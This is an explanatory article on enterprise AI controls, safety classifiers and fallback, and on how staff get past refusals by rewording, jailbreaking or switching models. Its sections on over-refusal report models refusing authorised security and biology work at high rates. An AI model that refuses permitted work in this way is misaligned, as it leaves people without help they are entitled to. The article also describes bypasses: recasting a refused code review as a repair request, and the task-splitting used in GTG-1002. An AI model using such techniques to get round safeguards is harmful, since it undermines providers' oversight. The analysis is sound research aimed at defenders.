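# How users get around AI safety filters by jailbreaking or switching models, and what this means for enterprise controls

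## Who decides what an AI model will refuse at work

Language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series do not answer every request. The provider of a hosted model, the company that runs it and sets the rules for its use, adds safeguards that stop the model from helping with prohibited requests, such as writing malicious software or designing a pathogen. The press also calls these safeguards guardrails or filters. When a safeguard takes effect, the user gets a refusal, which can be a short message from the model or a block by separate software. Safeguards also stop some legitimate requests, which researchers call over-refusal. People who defend computer networks or work in biology encounter it more than most, because much of their work resembles the misuse that providers want to prevent.

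An employee who meets a refusal can drop the request, ask for an exception or go around the refusal. One way around it is a jailbreak, an input written to make a model answer a request that its safeguards should refuse. A jailbreak typically takes no more than a few English sentences, according to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The other way is model switching, taking the refused request to a different model, either by hand or with software that does it automatically. That model may belong to another provider, or it may be an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, modify and run on their own machine without going through a provider.

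This matters to employers because they buy access to hosted models and, knowingly or not, rely on the models' built-in refusals. A bank may never have written a rule against using AI to build malware, since the model it pays for refuses to do so. If staff can get around those refusals, what does the organisation control?

### Before the request leaves the company

An incident responder at that bank, whose job is to work out what happened after a break-in, might find an unfamiliar script on a colleague's laptop. The responder wants a hosted AI model to explain what the script does. On its way out of the bank, the request goes through several controls, most of which large companies installed for reasons unrelated to AI.

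The laptop runs endpoint management software, which lets the employer decide what programs a work device may run and can stop staff from installing an unapproved AI app. To reach the approved AI service, the responder logs in through single sign-on, which uses one company identity for every approved service, so the bank knows who is using the account and can close it the day that person leaves. The traffic then crosses a web proxy, a server between the company's network and the internet that can block websites by address or category. Data-loss prevention software scans outgoing data for items such as card numbers, passwords and client files. If the script contains a customer's account details, the software may block the request.

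Some companies send their AI traffic through an AI gateway, a server that can log, filter and route it. A gateway can restrict staff to certain models or block certain departments from using them. Audit logs support all of these controls with time-stamped records of who did what, which investigators read afterwards.

The employer decides what to block at this stage, usually because of the data or tool involved and rarely because the script is dangerous. These controls work only on devices, accounts and networks that the employer manages. They don't cover a personal phone on a mobile connection or an open-weight model on a home computer. Security teams use the term "shadow AI" when staff use AI tools for work without the employer's approval.

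Companies that build their own products on a hosted model can add further safeguards. Anthropic suggests that they limit users to a fixed set of prompts, switch on extra moderation filters and suspend repeat offenders. They can also choose to attach a scrambled user ID to each request, which lets Anthropic trace a violation to one person without learning that person's name.

### Inside the provider's service

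Suppose the gateway lets the responder's request through. From here on the provider's safeguards apply, and the bank has little say in them.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, sorts guardrails by when they act: before the prompt reaches the model, while the model is computing, or after it has produced a response. It uses "guardrail" only for checks outside the model, and treats the model's own training to refuse as a separate defence. By its definition, a jailbreak succeeds only if both defences fail, meaning that the guardrail allows the prompt (or the response, if that is what it inspects) and the model's response is harmful.

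The outer check on incoming text is an input classifier, a separate AI system that estimates whether a prompt falls into a prohibited category. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers at once, each to detect a particular kind of harm. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on its Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. The attached script could therefore trigger a block even if the responder's question was harmless.

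If the classifier passes the prompt, the model may still decline. Providers show a model thousands of requests that it should not answer, and through reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, the model learns to recognise similar ones. The Star calls this method only partly effective. A trained refusal can also be partial. The model might describe what the script does but decline to repair a broken part of it. When a classifier flags a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can also steer the answer without blocking it by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's words.

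The last check is an output classifier, which scores the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway. Anthropic's earlier design scored the output without the prompt, which left a gap because some answers look harmless until one knows the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) closed much of that gap with an "exchange classifier", which first assesses the prompt and then evaluates each batch of output together with it.

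Checking every exchange with an accurate classifier takes a lot of compute, so one system splits the work into two stages. The first classifier uses little compute and screens all traffic, passing anything suspicious (about a tenth of traffic, in one version) to a second, more accurate one. Only the second can refuse, so the system can tolerate many false alarms from the first. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the main model already computes as it writes. Running in the background on real traffic, this system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. However, those classifiers covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which very few office requests involve, so the 0.05% figure doesn't indicate what a security team should expect.

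Some checks apply to a whole account rather than a single request. With GPT-5.6, a model from 2026, OpenAI can temporarily add checks to everything an account sends if its systems have classed a high volume of the account's recent requests as potentially risky. An incident responder who spent the week working on malware could also wait longer for an answer about a spreadsheet.

### Fallback to a weaker model

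When a safety filter blocks a request, a different model may still answer it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted organisations. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When one of these classifiers fires, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5, which is called fallback.

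Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they would catch harmless requests. They fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes sessions spent drafting letters or fixing spreadsheets. The company tells people with cybersecurity tasks on its current help page to expect high fallback rates.

What the user sees after a block depends on how the request arrived. In Anthropic's apps, a notice explains the switch, a label shows which model answered, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation. Requests from other software through the API, the provider's programming interface, get no fallback by default. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, the software instead receives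 a response marked as a refusal, normally with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The developer can let Anthropic choose the fallback model, name up to three from a permitted list, or leave the refusal in place. In a company that builds its own AI tools, a programmer may therefore decide what happens after a refusal, perhaps without anyone in security or compliance having considered it.

Fallback is a kind of model switching that the provider designs. The classifiers on Fable 5 exist largely to keep the strongest capabilities from being used on certain subjects, so Anthropic may be willing to let Opus 4.8 answer a question that Fable 5 refuses. Opus has its own safeguards and can also refuse, and a few requests, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, get no fallback.

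OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which classifiers sent suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cyber capabilities. With GPT-5.6, users may instead see an option to retry on a faster, weaker model while a check runs. OpenAI adds that switching models this way does not bypass its usage policies.

Employees can report a visible refusal, but a deliberately weakened answer just looks like a poor one. The launch version of the system card for Fable 5, the technical report that accompanies the model, described interventions that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about building frontier AI models. Willison (2026) quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, objecting that users would not know when this happened. Anthropic changed course, and the current card instead lists the subject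 among those that trigger the ordinary fallback, with a notice in the apps.

### Two policies and the law

The provider's safeguards are based on its usage policy, which sets out what customers may use the model for. The employer's acceptable-use policy is a separate document that covers which AI tools staff may use, for what, and with which data. The names are easy to confuse, and Anthropic uses both for its own rules.

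Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds anyone who submits inputs, including people who use Claude through an employer or a cloud reseller. It prohibits finding or exploiting weaknesses in a computer system without the owner's authorisation, but explicitly allows this work on one's own systems or within an official programme for reporting flaws. It also prohibits jailbreaking without prior authorisation from Anthropic, so a bank can authorise an attack on its own servers but not a jailbreak of Claude.

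The four cases below assume that the employer requires staff to use the company account, bans them from putting internal documents into personal accounts, and has no rule about jailbreaks.

| What the employee does | Provider's usage policy | Employer's acceptable-use policy |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model, on the company account, to explain a malicious script found on the bank's own laptop | Satisfied | Satisfied |
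| Summarises an internal incident report on a personal account | Satisfied | Broken: unapproved account, internal data |
| Jailbreaks the model, on the company account and with a manager's approval, to finish an authorised test of the bank's servers | Broken: no authorisation from Anthropic | Satisfied |
| Uses the company account to look for a way into a competitor's network | Broken | Broken |

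Neither policy determines what the model will do. It may refuse the request for the malicious script, although both policies permit it, because a classifier works from text and cannot verify who owns the laptop. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". The model will probably summarise the incident report, however.

The penalties also come from different places. A provider can warn a customer who breaks its terms, slow the service, or suspend or close the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025, but that total covers far more than jailbreaking and does not show how many belonged to people at work. An employer can discipline or dismiss someone who breaks its acceptable-use policy. Courts and regulators deal with breaches of the law. Many countries make it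 a crime to enter a computer system without permission, and breaking into the competitor's network would clearly fall under such laws. A jailbreak during an authorised test is harder to classify, but on its face it looks more like a breach of contract than a crime. Anthropic's policy also bans illegal use, so a crime committed with Claude breaks the provider's terms too, but breaking those terms is not necessarily a crime.

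Providers have begun to give employers more evidence of misuse, but not more say over what a model refuses. With Fable 5, Anthropic started keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to detect misuse spread over many sessions, which banks and other regulated firms found hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a compromise from September 2026. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer's staff. This does not change how the model behaves, so a bank that wants fewer refusals for its incident responders still has to apply for vetted access, under which a provider loosens safeguards for users it has checked. The flags also cover only traffic to Claude, so they will not show the bank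 a request that an employee took to another company's model.

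## Why legitimate security and science work is refused

An incident responder who wants to understand a malicious script and a criminal who wants to improve it may send a model the same file and the same question. A safeguard that checks only the text cannot distinguish between them, even if the responder mentions working for a bank, because the criminal can make the same claim.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal et al., 2026) concludes that a safeguard cannot reliably infer a user's intent from the request alone. Models still respond to stated intent. The researchers sent three leading models two versions of a request to collect from cloud storage any files likely to hold passwords, then clear the activity logs. All three models refused the version that opened with a malicious purpose and complied with the one that didn't.

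So a safeguard can't reliably tell defenders from attackers. Refusing every request that resembles an attack blocks many defenders, while accepting users' word that they are defenders also lets in attackers who make the same claim.

### Refusals in a student competition

The most detailed evidence of how refusals hinder defenders comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, analysed 2,390 prompts that the students sent to three models, and the models' answers. The competition had authorised all the work, so the study counts every refusal as a mistake.

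The models refused 291 of the prompts (12.2%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained at least one of eleven terms common in attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students claimed authorisation, by saying that they were on the defending team or that the work was for the competition, and 11.6% of prompts without such a claim. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust these claims because people also use them in jailbreaks. Another possibility is that students mentioned their role mainly when they were asking for something that sounded bad. To test this, the researchers removed the claim from the prompts while keeping the technical content, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8%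 to 13.7%. This is decent evidence that the claim itself caused some of the refusals. But a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and the study does not report results for resubmitting the original prompts unchanged, so part of the fall may be chance.

Prompts with both an offensive term and a claim of authorisation had the highest refusal rate in the study, 50.0%. That group contained only about ten prompts, judging from the published percentages, so the rate deserves little weight.

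The models refused 43.8% of prompts about system hardening (closing unneeded services and tightening settings), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis. It is odd that hardening was refused most often, since it resembles an attack less than malware analysis does. The keyword rules that sorted prompts into tasks may partly explain this.

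Campbell and colleagues then looked at what predicts a refusal. They trained classifiers on different kinds of information to predict whether a model had refused a prompt, and scored each by AUC, the probability that it ranks a refused prompt as more likely to be refused than an answered one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. A classifier based only on whether a prompt contained offensive terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, barely better than chance. One that used embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, scored 0.827.

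This is consistent with the finding about vocabulary. The percentages imply that only about 5% of the prompts contained any of the eleven terms, and that roughly 250 of the 291 refusals went to prompts with none of them, so a list of suspicious words can't explain those refusals. More likely, the models learned to refuse anything close in meaning to an attack, which includes defenders' questions because defenders have to discuss attacks. However, embeddings also reflect word choice, and predicting a refusal accurately doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

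All three models date from 2024, so the exact numbers may be out of date. They may also be too high, because the researchers detected refusals by searching answers for set phrases, including warnings that something "could be misused". A complete answer with a warning attached could therefore count as a refusal. Three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and found refusals in 35%, while the software found them in 50%. If the software overcounted by the same proportion across the whole dataset, the 12.2% figure would fall to about 8.5%, although refusals were evidently far more common in the hand-labelled sample than in the dataset.

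The overcount may also distort the comparisons. A model is more likely to add a warning when it explains an exploit than when it explains a log file, so the software may have overcounted most where the study reports the most refusals. Apart from the rewriting test, the results are correlations. Prompts with the word "exploit" may also have asked for riskier things.

### Rates on 2026 models

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 430 security flaws, most of them from real software. For each flaw, a model had to explain it, produce a proof of concept, and build an exploit, each in a separate session. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real, such as an input that crashes the program. An exploit uses the flaw to take control or steal data.

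Three security experts rated how close each proof of concept would bring an attacker to a working attack. By their ratings, 587 of the 1,290 requests were safe: all 430 explanations and 157 of the proofs of concept. Five of the seven closed models (those whose developers don't release the parameters) refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones.

GPT-6 Astra refused 28% of requests overall. It explained almost every flaw and refused every proof of concept, a crude rule that a security team could still plan around. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 62% overall, including every proof of concept and, by the study's figures, nearly half of the requests for an explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 refused lower-risk proofs of concept more often than higher-risk ones (93% against 76%). It also tended to stop late, after processing an average of nearly 250,000 tokens (the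 word fragments by which providers usually bill), so a refusal could waste a defender's time and money.

Filters outside the model accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, so a user who explains their job is mostly explaining it to a classifier. Saebo and colleagues added a few sentences of background to 50 of the tasks, for instance that the user worked on the software's security team. Three of the five models they tested this way barely changed. Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests, dropping from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on the background. Another model refused fewer of the risky requests, which means the added background can also help a dishonest user.

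These rates depend on where the researchers drew the line between safe and risky. Pairs of experts gave the same score on a four-point scale only about half the time, although 82% of pairs put a request on the same side of the line. A provider could also reasonably decide to refuse all proofs of concept, and by that standard GPT-6 Astra made very few mistakes. The difference between these figures and Scale AI's 12.2% doesn't show a trend, because the students asked about whatever came up during the competition, while the benchmark covers only vulnerability work.

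An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps on a real system, could in principle look for evidence of whose system it is. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of eight models on offensive tasks. In one set of trials, six refused 5% of the time or less. GPT-5.2 refused most often, at 62%, and 13 of its refusals came after it had recognised that it was working in a production environment, meaning a system in real use.

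### What security professionals say

In July 2026 TechCrunch published interviews with people whose job is to find software flaws. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026) summarised them in Russian. According to that summary, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, said that it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Attackers may have no way to reach the flaw, or it may depend on a rare configuration. Researchers also rerun an attack after a fix to check that the fix works. A filter that blocks exploits therefore also stops researchers from confirming flaws and testing fixes.

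An unnamed employee of a smartphone component maker that had not joined a vetted access programme said the model stops as soon as it detects a security task. Chris Thompson, head of the security firm RemoteThreat, said refusals push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models such as GLM. But refusals were not everyone's main concern. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, which buys undisclosed software flaws, said his colleagues use hosted models mostly to work out how programs function. They look for flaws and write exploits on local systems so that valuable material never leaves the company. Other researchers did not consider the filters a great obstacle because they use AI only for preparatory work.

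A reporter chose these few people, and most of them work in a part of the industry that wants fewer restrictions. Their accounts help explain what work refusals interrupt, but not how often.

Refusals also affect people who don't work in security full time. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer knew about vetted access but objected to waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention.

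For an organisation under attack, the worst effect of a refusal may be the delay. *The safety penalty*, an essay from Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, argues that each refusal forces an analyst to go back to working by hand while the attacker carries on. Its main example is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, its usual hosted model refused the forensic work, and the team lost time moving to an open-weight model. The essay gives no refusal rates but advises security teams to measure their own, which few seem to have done.

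All this gives people a motive to work around refusals and shows them that workarounds can succeed. Antipov reports that a model might answer a request in full one day, give a trimmed answer on another and refuse on a third. Someone who has seen this will expect a second attempt, or a second model, to have a fair chance of working. Both studies found that explaining the job honestly may not help. And if the system's owner has already approved the work, getting past the refusal may not feel like breaking a rule.

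### Biology and chemistry

The evidence from the sciences is thinner. It appears to consist only of scattered individual complaints and benchmarks made of constructed prompts, with no record of biologists or chemists at work comparable to Scale AI's.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful of the benchmarks. It contains 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 sets of three. Each set repeats the same task with three different target proteins: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. The researchers tested 19 models in May 2026. On the ordinary human proteins, Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 76.6% and GPT-5.5 57.9%. Three other Claude models refused about a third of the time, and the other thirteen models refused 6% or less.

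A low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean good judgement. Three of the thirteen models also answered nearly all of a separate set of openly harmful prompts. To measure judgement, Weidener and colleagues subtract a model's refusal rate on ordinary proteins from its rate on the most dangerous targets, so a perfectly selective model scores 1 and an indiscriminate one scores 0. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.667, but its successor, Opus 4.7, scored only 0.234 because it refused more than twice as many prompts about ordinary proteins. Both versions refused every prompt about the most dangerous targets. The measure is debatable, because those prompts also described legitimate research and some of the refusals may have been mistakes.

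Refusal rates also varied by task. When the target was harmless, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of questions about predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% of those about designing an enzyme. Researchers increasingly chain such tasks in automated pipelines, where a single refusal can halt the whole run.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reaches a similar conclusion from tests of 16 combinations of model and supporting software. Models refused routine tasks at significant rates while missing many hazards the testers had concealed. LatchBio attributes this to safeguards that respond to the wording of a request rather than the biology involved.

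In August 2026, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*. The change helps people who want to understand a lab result or study for an exam much more than it helps working scientists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and that Fable 5 therefore "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

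Individual accounts are consistent with this. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a question about removing human cells from patient samples before sequencing the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, criticises blanket refusals of ordinary academic work and warns that vetted access may favour researchers at selected institutions. *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers* makes a similar complaint about disease-prevention research. People who get answers have little reason to write such posts, so these accounts can't show how common refusals are.

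There is even less evidence on chemistry. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) includes a test of whether models distinguish harmless molecules from controlled ones when a user asks how to make them. When set to reason at length, Muse Spark 1.1 refused requests for both kinds, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were much more permissive, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost nothing. A chemist's experience will therefore depend on the model, but how often working chemists run into refusals is unknown.

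### Why providers stay strict

A provider can accept that most of the people it refuses are honest and still think it right to refuse them. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the people who send a certain request are attackers, that answering an attacker does harm *H*, and that answering anyone else brings a benefit *B*. Refusing everyone is then the better choice whenever

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

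If the harm from helping an attacker is ten thousand times the benefit of helping a legitimate user, the provider should refuse even when only one sender in 5,000 is an attacker and the other 4,999 are legitimate. A high rate of over-refusal therefore doesn't prove that a filter is badly set. Linder and colleagues give a reason to expect such a large gap between harm and benefit in cybersecurity, where a small share of attacks causes most of the damage while the benefits of defence are spread thinly over many users. In biology the worst case is a pandemic, so the same reasoning supports even stricter filters.

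Attackers do pose as defenders. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 under the name GTG-1002. Its operators used Claude to help break into organisations, dividing the work into requests that each seemed minor on their own. Linder and colleagues cite the campaign as an example of how requests in defensive or administrative language can serve an attack.

Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* counts five case studies of biological misuse in a report that Anthropic published in September 2026. The headline may be too strong, at least for one group of researchers whom Anthropic cut off. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* stresses that the company doesn't know whether they were trying to develop a pathogen. It does know that they got around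 its geographic restrictions and hid the purpose of their work. A provider that accepted every plausible explanation would have had no reason to stop them.

Critics can accept all of this and still dispute the size of *H*. Only the harm that the provider's answer adds should count, and a refusal prevents very little if an attacker can get equally good help from an open-weight model. Cisco Talos makes this argument in its essay, saying that attackers can simply pick a model that doesn't refuse.

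The same group's study of chat histories and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally exposed online complicates the argument. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels were using mostly closed models, which suggests that refusals on those models could hinder attackers. But Axios also reports that the hackers bypassed the guardrails easily. Many of the logs came from machines running hosted products such as Claude Code and Gemini, so they may be poor evidence about criminals who use only open-weight models.

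### Rating the request instead of the person

Since intent is hard to read, Linder and colleagues propose that safeguards ignore it and judge the technical content of a request. They worked with security experts who labelled example prompts and looked for pairs that had the same labels but seemed to deserve different answers. They revised the labels until they found no more obvious pairs, which left five properties.

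A developer at the bank might ask a model to scan the bank's private code for common security flaws. Linder and colleagues rate such a request as contributing minimally to an attack, and a close variant as quite common among defenders. The other three ratings below come from applying their definitions to the bank.

| Property | What it measures | Rating for the code scan |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Minimal: it finds flaws but does not exploit them |
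| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Medium: flaws in a bank's code could lead to large losses |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer demonstrates | Apprentice: about one to three years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Significant: it covers many kinds of attack |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders ask for this | Quite common |

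The same ratings can lead to approval or refusal, depending on how much risk the provider will accept. Linder and colleagues sketch three example policies. The strictest allows only requests with low offensive risk, so it would refuse the scan. The two looser policies allow a request with otherwise the same ratings even if the model would do more of the attack. If the developer also asks for a working exploit, the model's contribution rises to "meaningful". If the model is asked to find targets and run the exploit against them, its contribution gets the highest rating.

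A policy like this would at least be consistent. Mentioning the security team would not affect the answer, and two people who asked for the same thing would get the same answer. But experts rated the examples by hand and sometimes disagreed, and nobody has yet shown that software can assign the ratings accurately across millions of requests. The framework also rates each prompt separately, so it would miss an operation like GTG-1002 unless the provider also tracked the combined effect of requests.

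It would not help the bank's penetration testers much either. They need working exploits, and their requests would get the same ratings as a thief's because, under the framework, ratings don't depend on who is asking. Linder and colleagues suggest a form of vetted access for users like these.

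## Rewording and jailbreaking a refused request

After a refusal, the bank's incident responder can analyse the script by hand, explain who is asking and why, reword the request, try a jailbreak, or switch to another model. Explaining is the most transparent option, but in the tests described above it often made no difference and sometimes made a refusal more likely. Rewording is the obvious next step because it takes a minute, needs no new account and feels much like retyping a search that brought up the wrong results.

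### How people react to a refusal

Two experiments have measured how people feel about refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people online and showed each of them eight short exchanges with a chatbot. For each exchange, participants read a question and a harmless or malicious reason for asking it. For example, someone might ask about classic jokes to compile a coffee-table book or to find ways to offend people. Participants then saw a prepared answer in one of five styles: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, a vague answer with only general information, or a full answer. They immediately rated things like the answer's helpfulness, their frustration and their willingness to use the system again on seven-point scales.

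Participants' ratings depended mostly on whether the answer matched what they expected. Their assigned reason for asking had almost no effect, and they preferred a full answer even when that reason was malicious. Among the four styles that left something out, the vague answer did best and drew fewer than half as many negative reactions as a flat refusal.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that providers should put more effort into better refusals than into detecting intent. This advice is doubtful for security work, because the vague answer, as the study defines it, looks cooperative and doesn't indicate that anything is missing. That matters little to someone collecting jokes, but an incident responder could mistake a few general remarks about a script for a proper analysis.

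In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to repeated AI refusals. Each of the 599 participants rated 18 responses to general questions on subjects such as health and law. The responses included correct answers and plausible but false ones, and some groups also saw a few or many refusals, with or without an explanation. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, but they were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explanations made occasional refusals easier to accept but did not help when refusals were frequent.

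If that last result carries over to safety refusals, politer wording will help least with the people who are refused most often, such as malware analysts. It may not carry over, because the system in this experiment refused when it supposedly lacked information or had found conflicting information, and people may react quite differently to a refusal that treats them as possible criminals.

Neither experiment observed professionals jailbreaking a model at work. The participants had no deadline and nothing to gain from a second attempt. The hackers' chat logs that Cisco Talos studied come closer to real behaviour, but the hackers had no employer's rules to break. The interviews and personal accounts in the previous section suggest why a professional might try jailbreaking, but not how many do.

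### The same investigation, described twice

TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) describes a lab exercise in which a team at ExtraHop, a threat detection software vendor, asked AI agents to investigate whether attackers had exploited a flaw in the Windows version of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Many models refused when the request named the flaw and asked about signs of an attack. When the team described the investigation differently but just as accurately, most models completed it, though one major model refused every version.

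This account is the recollection of one vendor executive, Paul Giorgi, who gave no figures and named no models. The second version also organised the task differently, so the wording may not fully explain the change. ExtraHop also has an interest in the subject, since its chief executive argues in the same article that defenders should be free to change models.

Still, the exercise shows how hard it is to say where rewording ends and jailbreaking begins. Most people would call this ordinary rewording, because nothing in the second description was false and the work was as defensive as before. But the team also changed a refused request until models accepted it, which could equally describe a jailbreak.

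### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026 a disagreement about a similar rewording cost all users of Claude Fable 5 access to the model for nearly three weeks.

Anthropic released the model on June 9. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report describing how its researchers had got past the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model, although an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for feedback. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions.

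The details of the research come from people outside Amazon. One is Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic privately showed her the paper. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gathered open-source code with known flaws and added new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security problems, but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the fixes work.

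Moussouris denies that this was a bypass. Defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and she thinks no provider could remove a model's ability to do this work without making the model worse at repairing software.

Anthropic responded on the evening of June 12 with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which said the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow, potential jailbreak. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. By the end of the month, Anthropic itself was calling the method a bypass. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also disclosed that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

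Moussouris describes test scripts and Anthropic describes a demonstrated exploit, but the two accounts may be compatible. A script that checks a fix often has to try to exploit the original flaw, so the same script may look like a test to a defender and an attack to a worried official.

The government's reasons reached the public mostly through unnamed officials. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department's order, which Anthropic said gave no details of the security concern. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the problem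 as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access.

Anthropic and the government agreed on more than their statements suggest. Anthropic judged the bypass by its output, which weaker models could also provide, while the government seems to have judged it by the abilities the safeguard was meant to block. The government's concern is reasonable if one small bypass makes larger ones likely, but nobody has publicly shown that this one led to any ability unique to Mythos.

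The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A bank that had built its incident response around Fable 5 would have lost access to the model on a Friday night because of prompts that another company's researchers typed.

Dozens of security experts then signed an open letter against the controls. They argued that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that export restrictions on AI models may sometimes be justified but wanted clear rules and a transparent process. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June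 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards for testing.

It also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and, Anthropic says, agreed that both versions were extremely strong. But the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had thus tightened its safeguards against what it described in the same announcement as routine defensive work. In July, with the model back online, Moussouris still complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that affected defenders.

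### Three definitions of a jailbreak

Much of this dispute depends on what counts as a jailbreak. One definition, based on intent, is any deliberate attempt to get past a safeguard. Amazon's researchers were apparently looking for a way past Fable 5's safeguards, which would make their repair request a jailbreak. The ExtraHop team knew that models had refused and kept changing the request, so theirs probably was one too. But a developer who asked for the same repair without having seen a refusal would not be jailbreaking, even if the wording was identical.

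A provider's filter can't apply this definition because it can't detect what a user is thinking. An employer has a better chance because it can ask the person. Counting only people who mean harm would clear both teams, but also a bored employee who tries a well-known jailbreak to see what happens.

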